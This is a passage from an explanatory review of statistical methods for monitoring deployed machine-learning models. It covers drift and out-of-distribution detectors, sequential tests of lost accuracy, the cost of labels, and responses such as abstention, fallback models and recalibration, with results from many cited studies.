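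Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data about adults' incomes, with 14 features and no real change. One detector, the Population Stability Index, is common in credit scoring. It sorts each feature into ten bins, compares the share of inputs in each bin and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. With 50 inputs a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it never did. The fixed threshold does not account for random variation, which is large when a bin holds only about five inputs. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the tables list identical counts with and without it, so the simulation is not good evidence for this.

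### What batch tests detect

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods in *Failing Loudly*, an early study that is still often cited. They used small images of handwritten digits and of animals and vehicles, and altered the test images in ten ways, such as by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level, with a Bonferroni correction for the KS tests.

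| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not tested |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's outputs worked best overall. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the mildest noise only 10% of the time. Shifts that changed only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. The detection rate for these was 25% with 100 images and 54% with 1,000.

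The detectors sometimes flagged harmless shifts. In one test, the reference photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the new photographs showed them from the opposite range. The detectors detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate on the new photographs. The detectors even flagged a difference between the digit collection's standard training and test sets, where the sixes were written at slightly different angles. To judge whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues labelled the images that the domain classifier most confidently classified as new and measured the model's accuracy on them, which tests for lost accuracy rather than changed inputs.

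*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) closely reproduced the earlier detection rates and then tested the methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The researchers gave each row an artificial label and changed how the label depended on the features, either gradually or suddenly, without changing the features themselves. A test of only the features could not detect this, just as no monitor without labels could detect the change in the website's moderation rules. Their tests therefore compared features and labels together, but many operators do not have labels in time to do this.

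The best method was a fast approximation of MMD. Under strong drift, it raised an alarm in 80.4% of the stretches of data where the labels had changed and 3.2% of those where they had not. The true false alarm rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers set the threshold using some of the same unchanged data. None of the methods could reliably detect drift that altered less than 0.6% of the labels.

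KS tests on single features raised an alarm everywhere, with or without drift. The main cause was that the table included columns that worked like identification numbers and the reference rows came from a different part of the data, so those columns always looked different. Sample size was not the main cause. An operator can avoid this by removing such columns and sampling reference and new data in the same way.

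### Scoring one input at a time

The simplest OOD detector flags inputs for which the model's *confidence*, the highest probability it gives to any class, is low. But the probabilities must add up to 100% across the known classes, so a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a photograph of a boat has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog", and it may well give 99% to one of them.

The *Mahalanobis distance* instead measures how far an input is from the training data in the model's internal features. These are the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer, often taken from just before the final layer. If h(x) is the list of features for input x, the score is

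M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature list for training examples of class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary, separately and together, within the classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, after scaling each direction by its usual variation.

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the nearest average along the first feature scores 10²/10² = 1, which is ordinary, while an input the same distance away along the second scores 10²/1² = 100, which is extremely unusual.

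Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, then measure what share of OOD inputs it also accepts. This share is called FPR95, and a detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%. They also report the AUC for telling OOD inputs from ordinary ones.

### Single images and batches from the air

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared both kinds of detector with drones in mind. They trained classifiers on one public collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others with the same types of scene. On the harder of the two, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for the smallest classifier and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the best one.

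Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors that scored single images did poorly. With the smallest classifier on the harder collection, scoring images by the classifier's confidence gave an AUC of 0.724 and left 83.0% of the shifted images undetected. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead raised the AUC to 0.773 but left 85.4% undetected. It also took 3.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.25 for confidence.

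Shift detectors that compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally did better, and they detected more shifts as the windows grew. The Cramér–von Mises test was the most consistent. It is similar to the KS test, but it adds up the squared gaps between two distributions instead of taking the largest gap. It flagged most shifted windows with only 16 images, while a method based on the Hellinger distance needed many more images.

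A shift is easier to detect from a window of many images than from a single image. The confidence detector flags 5% of ordinary images and 17% of shifted ones, so a single flag is weak evidence of a shift. An operator could instead raise an alarm when the detector flags at least 8 images in a window of 64. If the images are independent, this gives a false alarm in about 1.4% of ordinary windows and catches about 87% of shifted ones.

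The reported latencies exclude the time needed to collect a full window of images. A drone that classifies one image a second needs more than a minute to collect 64. Almansour and Tonguz also measured computing time on a server graphics card instead of a drone's own hardware. Computing time depended on the software too, since the same KS test ran faster in one library than in another. The main results for windows give detection rates on shifted images but no false alarm rates on ordinary ones, so they do not establish which method an operator should choose.

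### Harder benchmarks

Many tests of OOD detectors use images that look nothing like the training data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for difficult cases within ImageNet. They found 655 images in its validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes. For example, a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, was labeled "electric ray". Human reviewers checked each of the 655 images and gave it a specific new label.

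The researchers combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors. Even the best pairing accepted 64.4% of the unknown objects as familiar. It applied a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every feature list to the same length to a very large pretrained model. The study also covered models that match images to text, and no combination accepted fewer than 51%. These images are harder to detect than typical unknown objects because people had already mistaken them for known classes when ImageNet was built. With one strong classifier, the best detector's FPR95 on these images was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier set of carefully checked images.

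Detectors can do even worse outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no OOD examples to learn from had a median AUC within 0.01 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Classifiers that did learn from labelled examples had average AUCs of about 0.54.

How developers train a model also affects how well a detector works on it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 models with the same architecture and training data but different training methods. More accurate models were not reliably better at OOD detection. Many detectors worked well with standard training but did worse with other methods, such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. A developer who uses augmentation to make a model more robust should therefore retest its detector.

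### When the model and the detector share a flaw

A detector that relies on a model's features or outputs can miss the same things as the model. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found an example in models that classify skin lesions. Some photographs contained ink marks or colour charts, which were absent from the training images. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which does not. This is surprising because black ink looks less like what the model learned to examine.

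The researchers tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks. For most of them, performance dropped significantly when the unfamiliar object's colour differed from that of the region the model examines. Recolouring the same colour charts helped rule out other differences between the images. The researchers' explanation is that colour changes mostly moved the features in directions that already varied a lot in training, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight because it uses the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹. Removing those directions from the features reduced the problem for several detectors. The effect concerns small or subtle objects, since the detectors found large colour charts easily whatever their colour.

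Spurious correlations cause a related problem. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained models on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They then tested the models on landscapes without birds. These images are out-of-distribution (OOD) because neither "waterbird" nor "landbird" is correct, but they contain backgrounds the models may have learned to use.

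A detector based on the model's outputs accepted 59.9% of the empty landscapes with a 50% match and 74.4% with a 90% match. The size of that increase is uncertain because results varied by about 12 points between training runs. But the same trend appeared for images with neither birds nor matching backgrounds, such as photographs of house numbers, where the share accepted rose from 15.3% to 43.9%. The models also classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, which is good evidence that they relied on the background.

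The Mahalanobis distance was much better than confidence at rejecting unrelated images, but only slightly better at rejecting empty landscapes. With a 70% match, it accepted 0.8% of the unrelated images, compared with 47.5% for confidence. It accepted 69.4% of the empty landscapes, compared with 74.7% for confidence. When a model has learned to recognise landscapes, an empty landscape can be close to the training data.

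Ming and colleagues also proved that training on several environments does not necessarily help. Rosenfeld and colleagues had shown that a classifier trained on too few environments can still rely on spurious features. If it does, then for any confidence level below 100%, a background with a strong enough spurious signal can receive that confidence, even though it has no feature relevant to either class.

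A newer test suggests that the choice of features can reduce this problem. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compared a new detector, SPROD, with 11 existing ones on five datasets with spurious correlations. SPROD first averages the features of each class and uses these averages to classify the training examples. Waterbirds that it misclassifies as landbirds, often because they are on land, for example, become a separate group within the waterbird class. SPROD then reassigns each example to the nearest group in its class, recalculates the averages and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest average.

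Average AUC was 61.9% for confidence, 72.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, 80.3% for the distance to nearby training examples and 85.0% for SPROD. However, confidence beat the Mahalanobis distance on both datasets with many classes. SPROD accepted only 4.7% of the empty landscapes on Waterbirds, but 93.7% of the OOD images on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour and the OOD images showed bald men.

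Raising the spurious correlation in Waterbirds from 50% to 90% generally made detection worse, as in the earlier study, especially for detectors based on outputs. Fine-tuning the feature network on Waterbirds also generally made detection worse. An operator may therefore do better with a detector that uses features from a separate pretrained network, because that network has not learned the shortcuts in the model's training data.

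### When detection is provably impossible

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from ordinary examples alone. They call detection *learnable* for a set of possible situations if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in all of them.

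Detection is not learnable in general if ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can overlap. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's normal scans look exactly like scans from a faulty machine. The detector should accept such scans if faults are rare and reject them if faults are common. No amount of training data from working machines can show how common faults will be, so a detector trained only on that data can't learn which to do.

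Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable for a family of detectors that meets three conditions:

- The family has a finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how complicated its decisions can be.
- For every possible input, at least one detector in the family would reject it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs the detectors can accept as ordinary.

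Standard neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the first two conditions. When ordinary and OOD data do not overlap, detection with these networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection is more feasible when the ordinary data can come from only a finite number of known distributions. It is then learnable if, for each distribution, a single detector can come close to the lowest possible error on the ordinary data and on every kind of OOD data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

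Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that a lack of overlap between ordinary and OOD inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the detector can be of any kind. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and OOD inputs could lie in those gaps. But detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than some known distance from all possible ordinary inputs. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ordinary ones as the training set grows. If the ordinary inputs also occupy a region of limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough.

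Detection can also be learned without such a gap if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability density of either kind changes smoothly across inputs. These conditions help explain why detectors often work in practice despite the impossibility results. A photograph of an unfamiliar object may be far from every training example, but an X-ray with a faint new artefact may be almost identical to an ordinary one.

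## Tests of methods that detect lost accuracy

A detector that flags changed inputs does not show whether the model now makes more mistakes. The most reliable way to find out is to compare the model's predictions with correct labels as they arrive. A well-designed test can run continuously and still limit the risk of a false alarm over the entire time the model is in use. But it may need hundreds or thousands of labels to detect a modest loss of accuracy, so researchers have looked for methods that use fewer labels or none. Methods that use none depend on assumptions that nobody can check without labels.

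### Harmful and harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should respond to lost accuracy and ignore other changes. In one of their examples, one of two classes makes up 70% of the training cases but only 30% of the cases in use. This shift is harmless if the classes look very different, because the model still separates them. If the classes overlap, a change in their frequencies can raise or lower the error, depending on which class becomes more common.

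They also tested the conformal test martingale, an existing method that accumulates evidence that data no longer come from an unchanging distribution. They based its scores on correct labels so that it could reflect lost accuracy. But it behaved much the same during slow harmless and slow harmful drifts, and it consistently detected only sharp changes. Its evidence can also weaken as the new data become normal, even if the model still makes more mistakes than it used to.

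### A test that can run continuously

An operator could label some recent cases, calculate an ordinary 95% confidence bound on the model's error and raise an alarm if the bound is too high. This bound is valid for only one check, at a sample size fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated series of up to 1,000 outcomes and recalculated an ordinary 90% bound as the outcomes arrived. The bound had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the series.

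Their own test uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds with a stated chance of all being correct at once. It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a tolerance, ε, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Labelled cases from before deployment give an upper bound, U, on the model's original error.
3. As new labels arrive, the test updates a lower bound, Lₜ, on the model's average error since monitoring began.
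4. The test raises an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε.

Suppose U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the sequence of lower bounds Lₜ has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong. If all the bounds are right and the error has not risen by more than ε, then Lₜ is at most the current error, which is at most U + ε, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one wrong bound, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The proof allows the data to keep drifting, but it requires independent cases and a measure of error with a fixed maximum.

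Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Some alterations to the digits were harmless, and only one, moving them sideways, consistently did serious harm, though to a person it looks like the mildest change. In a second experiment, on photographs with three levels of added fog, only the heaviest fog consistently caused an alarm.

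The test is now easy to run because MAPIE, an open-source Python library, includes it. In the library's example, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the upper bound on the original error is 8% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the alarm threshold is 13%. The test raised no alarm over 800 cases from a stable stream. It detected an abrupt shift quickly and a slow drift once enough evidence had built up.

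### The cost in labels

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simple confidence bound that makes no assumption about how common errors are. The distance between the observed error and a one-sided bound is

w = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05, and 600 labelled cases give a distance of 5 percentage points. Halving the distance to 2.5 points takes four times as many labels, or about 2,400.

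Suppose a model got 10% of 600 labelled cases wrong before deployment. The upper bound on its original error is then 15%, and a tolerance of 5 points puts the alarm threshold at 20%. With another 600 labelled cases from deployment, the lower bound on its new error passes 20% only if the observed error is above 25%, so the model's error could double without causing an alarm.

That calculation holds for only one check. A Bonferroni correction can cover any number of checks if each later check gets a smaller share of the 5% chance of error. If the operator checks after every 100 labels and each check's share is inversely proportional to the square of its number, the bound is about 7.7 points from the observed error at 600 labels and 5 points at about 1,900. A hospital that confirms 20 diagnoses a week would collect 600 labels in 30 weeks and 1,900 in nearly two years.

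Hoeffding's bound is loose because it allows for outcomes as variable as coin flips. Bounds that adapt to the observed variation are tighter when errors are rare. In one of the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an adaptive bound based on 1,000 labelled cases was about 2.5 percentage points from the observed error, while a 95% Hoeffding bound would be 3.9 points from it.

Some of the tightest bounds come from imaginary bets. Suppose the permitted error rate is 10%. The operator starts with one dollar and, before each label arrives, bets that the model's prediction is wrong. The bet multiplies the money by 2.8 if the prediction is wrong and by 0.8 if it is right. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the operator can't expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set at 20 dollars has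 at most that chance of ever being false.

If the error rises to 25%, the money typically reaches 20 dollars after about 33 labels. If it rises only to 12%, even the best choice of bet takes about 1,400 labels. Shekhar and Ramdas prove a similar relationship in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), where the expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in error. Large failures therefore take few labels to detect, and most of the labelling effort in monitoring goes into trying to detect small ones.

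### Old successes and late labels

A test based on average error since deployment can be slow to detect a recent failure. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate over its first 1,000 cases and a 25% error rate after that. Its average error doesn't pass 15% until another 500 cases have arrived, even if the operator knows every label. If the error rate had stayed at 10% for the first 10,000 cases, it would take another 5,000.

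One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the limit on each test's false alarm probability. With one step a day and a δ of 0.001, the average time to a false alarm would be at least 1,000 days. But the operator gives up the stronger guarantee, because a monitor that runs long enough can be expected to raise a false alarm. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), Timans, Verma and colleagues use betting to test whether the error exceeds a limit as conditions change, and they also control false alarms.

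Late labels delay the alarm but do not invalidate the original test, which can process them in batches whenever they arrive. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, and a loan may take months to default.

The first labels to arrive can also be unrepresentative. The bank learns of a default when the borrower stops paying, but it may not know for years that a loan has been fully repaid. If it used every label as soon as it arrived, defaults would be overrepresented among its labels for recent loans. It could avoid this by waiting until it knows the outcome of every loan issued in a given month, but this would lengthen the delay.

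### Correcting cheap labels with true ones

An operator who can afford only a few true labels may be able to get many cheap ones from another model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. At each step, their method estimates the monitored model's error as

R̂ = (η/N) Σ ℓ(f(x̃ⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − η ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)]

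The first sum covers N cases without true labels and the second covers n cases with them. The monitored model's prediction is f(x), the true label is y and the cheap label is ỹ. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and η sets how much the estimate relies on cheap labels.

Suppose that η = 1 and that the error measured with the cheap labels is 12% on the cases without true labels. On the cases with true labels, the error measured with the cheap labels is 11%, but the actual error is 15%. The cheap labels understate the error there by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%. On average, this correction removes the bias however bad the cheap labels are, provided that the cases with true labels come from the same distribution as the others. An operator who obtained true labels only for the cases that doctors found suspicious would break that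 condition.

Zhang and colleagues used this estimate in the test from Podkopaev and Ramdas. In their experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The table shows the step at which the average error passed the limit and the average step at which each monitor raised an alarm.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with cheap labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
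| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Answering questions that become harder | 280 | 530 | 500 |

Adding cheap labels shortened the delay by 20% for the images and 12% for the questions. A more capable labelling model shortened it more. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled the questions and the method adjusted η during the run, the alarm came at about step 450, which cut the delay by roughly a third.

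The false alarm rate in the question task stayed below its 15% target. But the alarm times come from tests that allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a hospital with a stricter limit can expect longer delays before an alarm.

Model-generated labels can also slow detection. With η = 1, the estimate from a single step can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, which loosens the bounds. The labels speed up detection only if they predict the monitored model's errors well enough to outweigh this effect. Adjusting η from past data reduces the problem, and it helped most with the weaker labelling models.

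### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Without true labels, an operator can try to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. *Average thresholded confidence* does this with a threshold chosen on labelled data from before deployment. If the model was right on 900 of 1,000 labelled cases, the operator finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of the 1,000 exceeded, perhaps 70%. If 800 of 1,000 unlabelled cases after deployment exceed 70%, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

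This works if the model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy. It fails when the model is confidently wrong, as with the Waterbirds models that classified empty water scenes as waterbirds. It also fails under concept shift. When the website's moderators changed their rules, the estimated accuracy would have stayed at 90% while the filter's actual accuracy fell to 20%.

Some researchers have built sequential tests on similar signals. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor models that keep adapting to unlabelled data, because such models can still become bad enough to need replacing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method flags cases using a score that should be higher when the model is wrong.

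Suppose that before deployment the score flagged 5% of all cases by mistake, because the model was right about them, and that it now flags 15%. If mistaken flags still make up 5% of cases, the model must be wrong on at least 10%. The guarantee also holds if mistaken flags become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of cases in which the score misses an error. Checking this condition requires true labels. In the experiment with noisy images, this monitor raised no alarm during the test.

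### Disagreement among models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents another label-free method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It looks for inputs on which several plausible models would give different answers, and it is designed to ignore harmless shifts.

D3M trains the last layer of a network to produce a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. For each batch of inputs, it draws scores at random from these ranges to make many alternative sets of predictions, compares each set with the model's usual predictions, and records the highest rate of disagreement. It first does this for many batches of ordinary held-out data. Once the model is in use, D3M raises an alarm if the highest disagreement on a new batch is greater than in, say, 90% of the ordinary batches.

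D3M is based on the idea that models which agree on the training data may still disagree on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data do not determine the answer. If the models still agree, the unfamiliar inputs may be harmless. D3M does not need access to the training data once the model is in use, which helps when those data contain private medical records.

The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M and two other methods detected the shift at a 10% significance level. Detectron, an earlier method, also uses disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training during monitoring.

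| Shift | Inputs per batch | D3M | Detectron | Tests on the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| New photographs collected to match an old test set | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M detected far more of these shifts than tests on the model's outputs did, and about as many as Detectron, but its results were less consistent. For the heart disease data with 50 patients per batch, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs. A domain classifier detected 98% of those batches, but it would also respond to harmless changes.

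Nguyen, Shui and colleagues used hospital records to test D3M on both a harmless and a harmful shift. They first trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance barely changed in later years, and D3M raised fewer alarms than other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with growing shares of patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the drop. D3M's main advantage in these tests was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms.

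The theory behind D3M assumes that correct labels do not change, so it does not cover concept shift. D3M can also fail if the model was poorly trained, because plausible alternative models may then disagree as much on ordinary data as on new data. In that case, D3M detects a harmful shift little more often than it raises a false alarm. The alternatives also share internal features, because only the last layer varies. If those features leave out something important about the new inputs, all the alternatives can be wrong together.

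D3M's false alarm limit applies to each check, unlike the limit in the sequential test. At 10% per check, a hospital that checks monthly has about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the checks are independent.

### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

Operators also need to know what caused a loss of accuracy and whether fixing the cause would help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions by reproducing the shift on older data that is already labeled.

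Their main example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. A recorded drop in listening may mean that customers have lost interest, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the system may have failed to match customers with their listening records and filled in zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The inputs can look the same in both cases, but the effects on accuracy differ.

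Existing methods usually assume one kind of cause. Reweighting the old cases assumes that the customers themselves have changed. Optimal transport assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed, so it alters the inputs and keeps the old labels. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that were correct with the share of real cancellations that the model found.

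| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the cause it assumes. With both causes present, each was worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces each cause of lost accuracy separately. If the system's logs show that half the customer records failed to load, the method removes half the records from the old data in the same way. It then reweights the old customers to match the new ones, using only information that the fault did not affect. It runs the model on the altered data and compares the predictions with the old labels. To estimate the benefit of repairing one fault, it repeats the test without that fault.

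With missing data in the subscription example, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 13.5 points when the researchers assumed no change, 4.9 with reweighting and 3.0 with the new method. Across 12 other datasets, the average errors were 3.4, 2.6 and 1.7 points. The new method was usually the best of those tested, though for loan defaults, assuming no change sometimes gave a better estimate of the F1 score.

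Leest and colleagues also followed the subscription model through 12 simulated weeks with five faults. True labels took 37 days to arrive, but the method could give an estimate for each week's data without them. In week 6, many customer profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting an error in the payment data would have helped more, and the method identified this as the best repair. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score.

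But the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The drop was in the original data and was unrelated to the added faults. Reweighting assumes that customers with the same recorded characteristics behave as they did before, so it cannot reproduce a change that those characteristics do not capture.

The researchers added all the faults themselves and usually assumed the operator had identified them. In a real system, someone must first record enough about the data pipeline to reproduce each fault. The method also gives estimates with no guaranteed limit on false alarms, so it is better suited to choosing repairs than to replacing a test on true labels.

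### The case for statistical monitoring in medicine

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that clinical AI needs tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. They say existing monitoring is often manual and occasional, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a problem. Their argument covers models that make predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores, but not language models.

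One proposal is to test first for a change in the data, including the relationship between inputs and labels, and then for a loss of performance greater than a clinically meaningful tolerance. If performance has fallen, the hospital should identify the affected patients, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model. Many of the proposed tests, such as the t-test, are designed for a single comparison, so a hospital that repeated them every month would need a correction or a sequential test to limit false alarms.

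The most obvious objection is the cost of labels, which Dolin and colleagues treat as an open problem. This cost grows when a hospital wants to protect particular groups of patients, because a stable average can hide a decline in one of them. Keeping a Hoeffding bound within 5 points for each of ten groups, with a 5% chance that any of the ten bounds is wrong, takes about 1,060 labels per group, or 10,600 in total, for a single check.

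Labels that are easier to obtain may be less accurate. Hospitals can use billing codes instead of confirmed diagnoses, or readmission within 30 days instead of a 90-day outcome. Suppose a model that answers yes or no is wrong 10% of the time, and billing codes are independently wrong 5% of the time. Judged against the codes, the model will appear to be wrong 14% of the time. If the codes become wrong 15% of the time, its apparent error rises to 22%, although the model is no worse. A valid statistical test would detect the increased disagreement with the codes, but a hospital could mistake this for a failing model.

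A useful model can also change the outcomes the hospital later uses as labels. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses TREWS, a hospital warning system that reduced deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. If treatment saves a patient the system correctly flagged as high-risk, the warning can look like a mistake. This effect may change in size as doctors come to trust the system. Evaluating the model only on untreated patients would avoid the problem but leave out many of the sickest.

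These objections apply less to monitoring for severe declines in accuracy. For a single check, about 150 reliable labels are enough to put a 95% Hoeffding bound within 10 points of the observed error. A hospital that cannot afford to look for small declines could still use a sample of that size to look for a severe one, and spend its budget on properly confirming the diagnoses in that sample.

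## Experiments on responding to a detected shift

An alarm helps only if the operator can respond in a way that reduces errors. The operator first has to find out whether the world has changed or the system has a fault. Leest and colleagues point out that a change in the population may call for recalibration or retraining, while a broken data pipeline calls for a repair. Retraining on the output of a broken pipeline would fit the model to the faulty data. When there is nothing to repair, responses range from handing some cases to a person, which leaves the model unchanged, to updating the model automatically while it is in use.

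### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A model *abstains* when it gives no answer and passes the case to someone else. Usually it refers every case where its confidence is below a set threshold. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 scans it is least confident about. If a doctor reads those 200 and gets 20 wrong, the total falls from 100 errors to 60.

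A model can usefully abstain on unfamiliar inputs if it is less confident when it is wrong. This is often true for corrupted images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) found in *Tent* that a network's more confident predictions on corrupted photographs were wrong less often.

Reviewing flagged images takes more of the reviewer's time once the data change. A system that handles 1,000 images a day and uses the confidence detector Almansour and Tonguz tested on aerial photographs would send a reviewer 50 images a day before the shift and 170 after it. The classifier was wrong on about 16% of the shifted images, and the flagged images may not have included most of those errors.

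The method fails entirely under concept shift, because the model stays as confident as before. Once an operator learns that the website's moderation rules have changed, the operator has to send every post of the affected kind to a person, however confident the filter is.

### Falling back to an older or simpler model

An operator can keep a second model ready and switch to it when the main one fails. The backup can be a simpler model, in case an input breaks, or an older one, in case an update goes wrong. If the listening records in the music subscription example stop loading, a model that uses only age, country and payment history can take over until someone repairs them.

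Updating a model can make it worse. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, studied a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it on 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, then simulated its use on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. They left one version unchanged and refitted another every three months on the newest patients. The refitted version ranked patients less well, with an AUC of 0.570 compared with 0.603 for the unchanged version, so a hospital using it would have done better to return to the original.

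Comparing the accuracy of two models can take few labels. If both answer yes or no and they disagree on 80 of 1,000 cases, exactly one is right on each of those 80, and on the rest both are right or both are wrong. Labelling the 80 is therefore enough to compare their accuracy on all 1,000.

The older model can give inaccurate risks if conditions have changed since it was fitted. In the transplant data, mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second, so the original model overestimated risk, even though it still ranked patients better than the refitted model.

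### Recalibrating and resetting thresholds

*Recalibration* corrects a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. The standard method adjusts the log-odds:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the model's probability and p′ is the corrected one. The operator estimates the intercept, a, and the slope, b, from recent labelled cases. Changing only the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A slope below 1 makes extreme predictions milder. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a probability of 90% becomes 75%.

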